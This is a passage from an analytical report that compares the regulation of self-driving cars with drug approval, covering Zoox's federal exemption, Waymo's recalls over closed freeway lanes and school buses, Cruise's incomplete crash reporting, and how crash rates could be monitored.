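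Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Cruise had passed every stage under the older rules. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and in October the DMV suspended its driverless permits. The permit system let the state remove an unsafe operator quickly, though it had not kept that operator off the road.

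### The Zoox exemption

Zoox's robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals, so it can't meet every federal standard. In 2025 NHTSA let the company demonstrate specific vehicles on public roads if it didn't charge for rides. On 30 July 2026 the agency announced a commercial exemption, which waives parts of eight standards for two years and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year (NHTSA 2026). Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers.

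The exemption's conditions resemble those a drug regulator might impose. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox can't sell the cars to the public, must publish maps of where they operate, and must keep its remote operators in the United States. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, adds that the cars may not drive in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases and report monthly on events such as disengagements and traffic citations. It must also be able to stop every car at once if NHTSA finds an imminent danger.

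As the cars improve or problems appear, NHTSA can change these conditions through "operational authorizations", which it can revise without repeating the whole exemption process. NHTSA explains in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that a single set of terms for a car's whole life does not suit a technology that may start in a small area at low speed and later do much more. Danks and London had argued for a "dynamic" system for much the same reason.

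However, the legal question for the exemption was whether Zoox's vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the waived standards, not whether it drives as safely as a person. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle clearly met that test, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. This approach resembles the FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs, which let a company start selling a drug while it completed a larger trial. But the FDA had told those companies what the larger trial must rule out, and none of the conditions that Baker Donelson describes sets a limit on Zoox's crash rate.

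The exemption requirement also depends on the wrong feature of the car, its manual equipment rather than its automated driving system. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle lacks equipment such as mirrors and a brake pedal. Waymo, the largest American operator, did not need one because it built its fleet from cars with ordinary controls that already met the standards. NHTSA is now rewriting the standards for cars without controls, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. Unless Congress or NHTSA creates a replacement, this would end the only federal review before commercial service.

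Reason also objected to the exemption, this time because it might favour Zoox. NHTSA hopes to write a national standard based partly on the data it collects under the exemption, and Zoox could influence that standard because it is the only company with an exemption. Drug approval also goes to one company at a time, but a rival drug doesn't have to resemble the first one. A driving standard based on one company's cars could suit other companies' cars poorly, so NHTSA would do well to collect the same data from other operators.

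The Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), the voluntary scheme that NHTSA withdrew in June 2026, would have been a more logical gate because it was also open to cars with steering wheels. It had one level for cars that relied on a person to take over and another for cars that did not. Applicants would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management. But companies that expected to do badly could have stayed out, whereas drug companies cannot skip the approval process.

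### Setting the pass mark beforehand

| Gate | Closest drug stage | What the company must show | Who decides | Pass mark stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danks and London's simulation stage | Laboratory and animal tests | Acceptable decisions in simulated conditions | A body like the FDA | Left open |
| California, from a test driver to driverless testing | Phase 1 | 50,000 miles and a safety case | DMV | Miles only |
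| California, from driverless testing to deployment | Phases 2 and 3 | 50,000 more miles, a safety case, and data on crashes, braking and immobilised cars | DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxis | Miles only |
| NHTSA's demonstration exemption | Phase 2 | A suitable plan for named vehicles | NHTSA | No |
| Zoox's commercial exemption | Approval with a further trial to come | A vehicle as safe overall as a compliant one | NHTSA | Equal safety, but no crash rate |
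| AV STEP (withdrawn) | None, because it was voluntary | An independently assessed safety case and management system | NHTSA | No crash rate |

The FDA doesn't set a general pass mark for Phases 1 and 2 either. California is stricter than the FDA in the early stages, because the DMV has to approve each step, whereas a drug company can usually go ahead with its next trial unless the FDA objects. The FDA becomes much stricter in Phase 3, when the company must name its main outcome and its threshold for success before it sees the results.

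NHTSA could have set a threshold like that for Zoox, whose fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver before the exemption, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. At Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes over 2 million miles. A fleet could have no more than three over that distance if NHTSA wanted to rule out a rate 30 percent above the human one, with the usual 2.5 percent chance of error. A fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers would pass about 93 percent of the time, and one 30 percent more dangerous about 1 percent of the time. The actual limit for Zoox would depend on how often people crash on the streets it uses in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and NHTSA would have to settle that rate before looking at the company's record.

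A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test about 6 percent of the time. It would need to drive about 36 million miles, 18 times as far as Zoox had, for a 90 percent chance of passing. NHTSA could let such a fleet keep driving in limited numbers while evidence builds up, as it is doing with Zoox, but tell the company from the start how many injury crashes would end the expansion.

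## What exactly is approved when the software and the roads keep changing

Zoox would need to drive about 36 million miles for a fair test of its injury rate, and by then its cars would probably be running different software. Drug trials largely avoid this problem. A drug company tests one molecule at a stated dose in patients with a stated disease, and a patient who takes the pill ten years later gets the same molecule. An ADS gets new software several times a year, and the roads change too. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only if the two drive alike, and the old version's crash record can't show whether they do.

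### How much an old mile is worth

Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Suppose the company releases a major version every ten weeks, so each version drives 40 million miles. After seven releases the total is 280 million miles, close to Waymo's actual total. A regulator could count all of those miles, count only the current version's, or halve the weight of older miles with each release. The last three columns give the harm human drivers would cause over the miles that count, using Waymo's benchmark for crashes and the national rate for deaths.

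| Weight given to old miles | Miles that count | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 280 million | 1,056 | 60 | 3.1 |
| Halved with each release | 79 million | 299 | 17 | 0.9 |
| None | 40 million | 151 | 9 | 0.4 |

Even the strictest rule leaves plenty of evidence about injuries, since a version that matched Waymo's record so far would have about 27 injury crashes where human drivers would have 151. It leaves almost no evidence about deaths, because a version would need to drive 272 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers, nearly seven times what it drives before the next release replaces it. Halving the old miles at each release doesn't help much, because 20 + 10 + 5 million and so on never adds up to more than 40 million, however many years the fleet drives.

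Halving is an arbitrary choice. A better approach is to ask how much releases usually change the crash rate. Let *σ* be the typical size of that change, measured as the standard deviation of the change in the rate's natural logarithm. If the old version had *d* crashes, the logarithm of its rate has a variance of about 1/*d*, and the step to a new version adds *σ*². The old record is therefore worth about

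1 / (1/*d* + *σ*²)

crashes of the new version. If releases typically change the rate by about 10 percent, Waymo's 183 injury crashes are worth 65 crashes of the next version. At 20 percent they are worth 22, and no amount of old driving could be worth more than 25.

Jang estimated this quantity from 648 Waymo crashes and got a *σ* of about 1, which would make the entire record only as informative as a single crash. That estimate isn't safe to rely on, because it also implies that one version crashed about 14 times as often as another. Waymo publishes its mileage by area but not by software version, so Jang had no direct count of the miles each version had driven. Regulators could easily fix this by requiring companies to report mileage for every software version.

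### A new road is a new use

A company that wants to market an approved drug for a second disease must give the FDA evidence that the drug works for that disease. It can reuse some of its earlier evidence, such as data on how the drug affects the liver. Similarly, a company that extends its cars' operational design domain from city streets to freeways can reuse its evidence that the sensors detect a lorry, but not its evidence about junctions with traffic lights.

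Unlike a drug, which a doctor prescribes after diagnosing the patient, an ADS has to work out for itself whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for. A freeway can change overnight when a road crew puts out cones. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft guidance for the UN regulation would let assessors test a system inside its domain, at the boundary or outside it.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes was not evidence of how safely its cars drive on them.

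According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

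Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. A software update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every recalled car had the update by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Bay Area freeway service was only about to resume at the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

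Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It noted that three cars had entered a construction zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the recall's only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

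Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which in drug-trial terms is a return to the previous phase. The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a regulator watching only the crash rate would have had no reason to act.

More test miles might not have helped much either. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 5,000 miles and wrongly enters one in 50. California now requires 25,000 test miles before a company expands its operational design domain. The car would meet about five closures in that distance and have a 90 percent chance of handling them all correctly. The company could instead send test cars to planned roadworks until they had passed 150 closures without a mistake, which by the rule of three would put the error rate below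 2 percent. Drug companies similarly recruit patients at high risk. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones before it lifts the ban, and it would learn more from counting closures than miles.

A company can also narrow the domain while it looks for a remedy. When Waymo recalled cars in 2026 over flooded roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as a stopgap, according to NHTSA.

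It is hard to know which old evidence applies to a new city. Jang's model predicts between 0.14 and 8.3 reported crashes per million miles in Boston, a 58-fold range, before any self-driving car has driven there. The central estimate of 1.2 is lower than the actual rate in any of the four cities Jang studied, which is a reason to doubt it. The model treats Boston as most like San Francisco, based on roads, population, land use and past crashes. It accounts for rain and fog but not snow.

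### One fault in every car

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a software update can create a danger that earlier driving could not have revealed. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had passed 100 million miles the month before the release, NHTSA noted, but this behaviour appeared only with the new software. All 3,067 recalled cars had the fault.

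Shared software also lets a company correct every car quickly. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether the fix had failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

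Patients mostly react to a drug separately, so a trial of 3,000 people provides close to 3,000 independent observations. Waymo's 13 freeway incursions in the spring happened on just three days, in groups of one, five and seven. The count would have a standard error of √13, or 3.6, if the incursions were independent, but √(1² + 5² + 7²), or 8.7, if each day's group is really one event. Treating them as independent would therefore make an estimate of how often they happen seem far more precise than it is.

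A fleet with a good safety record can also carry the risk of a rare disaster. In the invented region, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and the fleet causes 50. Suppose the fleet gets five releases a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every moving car swerve at the same moment, killing 1,200 people. That adds an average of 60 deaths a year, which brings the fleet's average to 110 and makes it more dangerous than human drivers. Yet there is a 61 percent chance that no such fault would occur in ten years, and the record would then show half as many deaths as with human drivers. For this kind of risk, the sample size is the number of releases, not the number of miles. Fifty releases without a disaster show only that the chance is below about 6 percent per release.

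The nearest parallel in medicine to a faulty software release is a contaminated batch. In 2008, American patients had severe allergic reactions to batches of heparin, a blood thinner that doctors had used for decades, and some died. Someone had adulterated the ingredient with a cheaper substance so similar that the standard tests missed it. Heparin's long record was accurate but did not cover those batches. Unlike a bad batch, which usually reaches only some patients, a software release eventually reaches the whole fleet.

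A company can limit the damage from a faulty release by installing it on a few cars first. If 5 percent of Waymo's fleet ran a new version for four weeks, those cars would drive about 800,000 miles. A version five times as dangerous as the current one would have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one injury crash over that distance, but the current version would have a 41 percent chance too. A staged release is therefore better at revealing gross faults than modest ones. It can also miss a fault that appears only in particular conditions. The August 2025 release reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, before the first known school-bus violation on 22 September.

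### Rules that allow for change

Drugs also change after approval. Makers move factories and change inactive ingredients, and the FDA sorts these changes by how much they could affect the drug. A company can describe a minor change in its annual report, but must wait for approval before selling a drug with a major one. Software changes could be sorted into similar tiers, but choosing the right tier would be hard. The school-bus fault, for example, came from an update to the prediction software, which nobody would have expected to affect how the cars handled school buses.

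Some major changes to a drug require a bioequivalence study, as do most generic drugs. A few dozen volunteers typically take both versions at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. For each measure, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the versions must lie within 80 to 125 percent. If it does, the original drug's trials count for the new version too, and the manufacturer doesn't have to run a new trial to measure outcomes such as heart attacks.

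This would solve the problem of relying on miles driven by older software if driving had a measure comparable to blood concentration. A molecule has the same effect once it is in the blood, whichever factory made it. But two versions of an ADS might behave identically in 99.9 percent of situations and still respond differently to a school bus.

Regulators would do well to copy one rule from bioequivalence, which is that makers of generics compare their product with the original drug, not with another generic. If a regulator let each software release be up to 5 percent worse than the one before, the cars could crash 63 percent more often after ten releases, even though every release had passed. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would prevent this.

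The flu vaccine is closer to a software release. Makers change its strains most years, and the FDA accepts the new version without another large trial because the manufacturing process stays the same. This has nearly always worked, but in 1976 a swine flu vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme.

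Predetermined change control plans avoid the delay of seeking permission for every update. Congress authorised them for medical devices in 2022, and the FDA has issued guidance on using them for AI. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. In its application, it describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software for a new scanner. It also explains how it will make and test those changes, and what could go wrong. It might commit to the updated software catching at least as many strokes as before on scans kept out of the training data. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any version that meets it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

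A driving regulator could adopt this almost unchanged. It could let a company retrain its perception software against agreed tests, but require a new application for freeways or snow. A plan for Waymo could have specified how many closures the June software had to pass before the cars returned to freeways. The approach works less well for end-to-end systems, because retraining one can change any part of its driving.

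UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, makes it possible to know which software an approval covers. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates, keep track of the software behind each approved system, and check whether an update affects the approval. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Because the manufacturer makes the initial judgement, the threshold for deciding that an update affects the approval matters a great deal. In May 2026 the UN drafting group for automated driving still listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

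### Running the old tests again

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests on each new version to check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. A car company can run new software through thousands of recorded situations in a simulator before it reaches the road, and add every new failure to the collection. If Waymo had tested its August 2025 release on enough simulated stops for school buses, it might have found the fault before any child was at risk. A drug company can't repeat its tests this way, because it can't give a reformulated pill to the same 3,000 patients as if they had never taken the old one.

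Recordings become less useful when the new version behaves differently. If the old version waited behind a cyclist and the new one overtakes, the recorded cyclist can't react to the car. The simulator has to predict what the cyclist would have done, and that prediction may be wrong.

Passing the tests is also evidence only about situations like those in the collection. Waymo knew about 13 incursions when it wrote its June software, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

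An independent examiner should keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, because companies can prepare for tests they know. NHTSA's planned tests of driving skills could serve this purpose if companies had to repeat them for each major software release. The agency hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply, which they couldn't if some of the tests were secret.

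## Finding harm after approval

Tests can't cover situations that nobody has thought of, so regulators also have to look for harm once a product is in use. Drug regulators have done this for decades and still miss some harms. Self-driving cars record far more about their failures than patients do about side effects, but the companies that run the cars hold most of the records.

### How Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

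Drug regulators start with individual reports. Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about a suspected side effect, and a company that learns of a serious one not listed on the label must report it within 15 days. These reports work best for harms that are unusual and appear quickly. When a baby's bowel became blocked a week after a dose of RotaShield, the doctor had good reason to suspect the vaccine.

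Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, caused heart attacks, which are already common in the older people who took it. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR compared it with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group to test this, but to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

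A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group, because Merck wanted to know whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. In the Vioxx group, 46 of 1,287 patients had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

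Few doctors could have noticed the harm from Vioxx in their own patients. At the rates in the APPROVe trial, a doctor with 20 patients on the drug would see one extra cardiovascular event about every seven years. A driving fault could escape notice in the same way. If an automated driving system made ordinary rear-end crashes a third more frequent, each extra crash would look like any other rear-end crash.

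### What the FDA can do now

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, partly because of Vioxx. It told the agency to build a monitoring system, now called Sentinel, that uses the health records of more than 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep the records on their own computers, run the FDA's queries and send back the totals. The FDA can therefore count how many people took a drug and how many of them came to harm, and compare that rate with the rate among people who took something else.

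Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, shows why both counts matter. The FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors were used to bleeding on warfarin and may rarely have reported it. When the FDA checked health records through a pilot version of Sentinel, it found that new users of warfarin had bled about twice as often as new users of dabigatran. A later study of Medicare patients found fewer brain haemorrhages on dabigatran than on warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

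The FDA can also require a company to run another study or trial after approval, and it can restrict who gets a drug. For example, thalidomide treats a blood cancer but causes severe birth defects, so only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and female patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. When restrictions aren't enough, the company usually withdraws the drug itself. The FDA can force a withdrawal, but the process is slow. After a large trial found that Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, had no benefit, the FDA proposed withdrawing it in October 2020 but did not finish until April 2023.

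### What car companies must report

NHTSA relies heavily on its Standing General Order, which has required crash reports from named companies since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

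The order also covers crashes that a car contributed to without touching anything. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its comparison with human drivers. The rules are looser for driver-assistance systems. Companies don't have to file monthly reports on them or report a crash just because a vehicle needed a tow.

If the reports or other evidence suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It can demand records from the company, and the process often ends in a recall. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

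| Step | Drugs | American driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Reports from doctors, patients and companies | Crash reports from companies, complaints and news stories |
| Measuring the rate | Prescriptions and health records | No routine mileage reports, though NHTSA can ask for mileage in an investigation |
| Finding the cause | The FDA can require a new study or trial | NHTSA can demand records and answers |
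| Limiting use | Certified pharmacies and compulsory tests | Limits set by the company, by some states, or by NHTSA for exempted cars such as Zoox's |
| Ending use | Withdrawal of the drug | A recall, or suspension of a state permit |

Under UN Regulation No. 185, manufacturers will send in-service reports to the authority that approved the system, which can withdraw its approval. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, already requires a manufacturer to notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical event it learns of, if the system was on in the five seconds before the event. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving companies, quotes this requirement in comments to NHTSA.

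### Why a count of crashes is not a rate

Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove 2 million, the second crashed five times as often per mile. American companies don't have to report their mileage, and NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that the counts are not adjusted for mileage.

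A count of incidents can also rise over time because each mile or use causes more harm, because use increases, or because more incidents are reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues separated these causes in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They could calculate crash rates for self-driving cars in California because the state publishes test mileage. For 75 incidents they studied from a public database built largely on news stories, the average reporting delay was 170 days. They concluded that such a database could not measure risk by itself, and suggested that expert panels judge whether a type of harm was rare, spreading or under control.

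Drug regulators face the same problem with side-effect reports and partly get around it by comparing proportions. If liver failure makes up 5 percent of the reports about one drug and 1 percent of the reports about all others, the FDA has a reason to investigate. Jang's comparison of the mix of crash types works the same way. Neither method can show how often the harm happens.

Driverless cars produce much better raw data than drugs do. For a drug's side effect to be reported, a patient has to notice it, a doctor has to suspect the drug, and one of them has to file a report. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that, in the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. A driverless car records its speed, its position and what its sensors detected, and the operator usually knows about a crash at once. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa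 Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

Privately owned cars with driver assistance are more like drugs, because the manufacturer may not hear about a crash. Consumer Reports told NHTSA that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month after it happened.

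Drug regulators are better placed than self-driving car regulators to compare harm with use. Insurers and hospitals, which are independent of the drug's maker, hold records on patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. For robotaxis, the company itself holds both the crash records and the mileage data.

### How long a fleet takes to notice a doubling

Suppose a fleet has one type of crash, such as hitting an oncoming car while turning left, once every 10 million miles. A new software release doubles the rate. The company wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase, and at most a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed.

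Let *m* be the number of these crashes the company would expect at the old rate. At the new rate it would expect 2*m*. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard error of about ½ whatever its average, so the two square roots must be far enough apart to leave room for both kinds of error:

√(2*m*) − √*m* = (1.96 + 1.28) × ½, and so *m* ≈ 15.

The exact Poisson calculation also gives about 15 expected crashes, or 152 million miles, with an alarm at 24 crashes. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would need 38 weeks to cover that distance. For a type of crash that normally happens once every 100 million miles, the same fleet would need about seven years to drive enough miles.

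Monitoring a fleet five times as large would reveal the fault in less than eight weeks, but only after just as many crashes, about 30 on average, half of them caused by the new fault. A larger fleet therefore shortens the wait without reducing the number of people hurt before the fault is found.

If the company replaces its software every ten weeks, each release drives only 40 million miles. The expected number of crashes per release is four at the old rate and eight at the doubled rate. An alarm set at nine crashes would detect the doubling 41 percent of the time. An alarm set at seven would detect it 69 percent of the time, but would also go off 11 percent of the time when nothing had changed. A company tracking 20 types of crash this way would then get about two false alarms per release. That seems acceptable if an alarm only means that engineers watch the recordings, but far too many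 if it means taking the cars off the road.

The company can detect a problem sooner by counting the mistake that leads to the crash. If the cars misjudge an oncoming vehicle 100 times for every collision, the company could detect a doubling of those mistakes after about 1.5 million miles, provided the software can recognise them in the recordings.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

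The car had recorded the dragging, and senior people at Cruise knew about it by the next morning, when they began meeting officials from NHTSA, California's DMV and the city. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that staff had meant to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. Staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

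The DMV said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole recording. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. The following year it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

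The recording was complete, but the company decided what to tell officials about it, so better sensors wouldn't have helped. Drug companies have also reported evidence selectively. The published article on the VIGOR trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. But Merck had to send the trial data to the FDA, so the agency had the full count. Requiring companies to hand over the complete recording of every serious crash would give car regulators similar protection.

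### Waymo and the school buses

The Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report the incidents that led to its December 2025 recall, because its cars had passed school buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report that showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, and it opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

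Waymo's own monitoring had detected an incident on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing buses more often and traced the cause to the new software, according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA. Waymo found the problem quickly, and a count of injuries would not have revealed it.

The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count illegal passes by Waymo's cars. It recorded 19, one of them "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter quoted by The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had told the district about its software updates. On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios'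 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service but agreed to a software recall. Texas law kept the city from regulating the cars, so the district could do little except issue $300 tickets. By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes.

One of the January violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo with nobody inside stopped correctly for a bus that was loading pupils, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The recall had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, but that change could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.

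The recall query that NHTSA opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also examine what caused the school bus violations after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was.

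Waymo recalled its software even though it could have defended its cars by comparing them with human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. Surveys of American school-bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses around 40 million times a year, or about once every 80,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would illegally pass about 25 buses a week. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall. The company told Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

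That was the right decision even if Waymo's cars pass fewer school buses than people do and cause 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo could correct the fault without losing any of the fleet's safety benefit, because that benefit did not depend on passing school buses. A drug company whose medicine saves thousands of lives still has to recall a batch with broken glass in the vials. A good overall record does not settle whether a particular defect is acceptable, as the objection to net risk holds.

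The injury rate is more relevant to what should happen while a company works on the fault. By Waymo's figures, if human drivers replaced its cars, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles. So stopping the service for eight hours a day could also hurt people, if passengers switched to human-driven cars. Waymo could have offered Austin a narrower measure, such as keeping its cars off bus routes at those hours, or having them wait behind any stopped school bus until a second person had confirmed it was safe to go.

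### Who should see the data

The Department of Transportation asked Congress in July 2026 for "national data-sharing initiatives" as part of a wider law on self-driving cars, according to Fischer. NHTSA also plans to turn the Standing General Order, which expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation. It has said the proposal may require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda also lists a planned NHTSA rule on driving tests, which would identify measures to "predict and to track safety outcomes".

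NHTSA has so far refused to add a mileage requirement to the order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the order is meant to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, so a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone would still not appear in the reports.

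The carmakers' alliance says the current order is already too burdensome. NHTSA estimates that all the reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, at about two hours per report. The alliance replies that companies must also examine many crashes that turn out not to qualify, and that about half of new models now come with driver assistance. It wants NHTSA to drop driver-assistance systems from the order, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, and stop collecting reports of minor damage.

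The objection is reasonable for driver assistance, where a manufacturer may have to work out from an insurance claim whether a system was on, but it is weak for robotaxis. NHTSA's estimate for automated driving comes to 166 hours a year for each company, or about a month of one person's time. A robotaxi operator already knows how far its cars have driven, so adding one figure a month for each city and software version would take little more work.

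The alliance also complains that the data can't support valid comparisons because they lack mileage, but its proposed changes to the order don't include reporting mileage. It would support a national repository of data for a federal framework if states and cities could no longer require their own reports. That would spare companies from reporting the same crash several times, but California would be worse off if the repository left out the test mileage that the state now collects.

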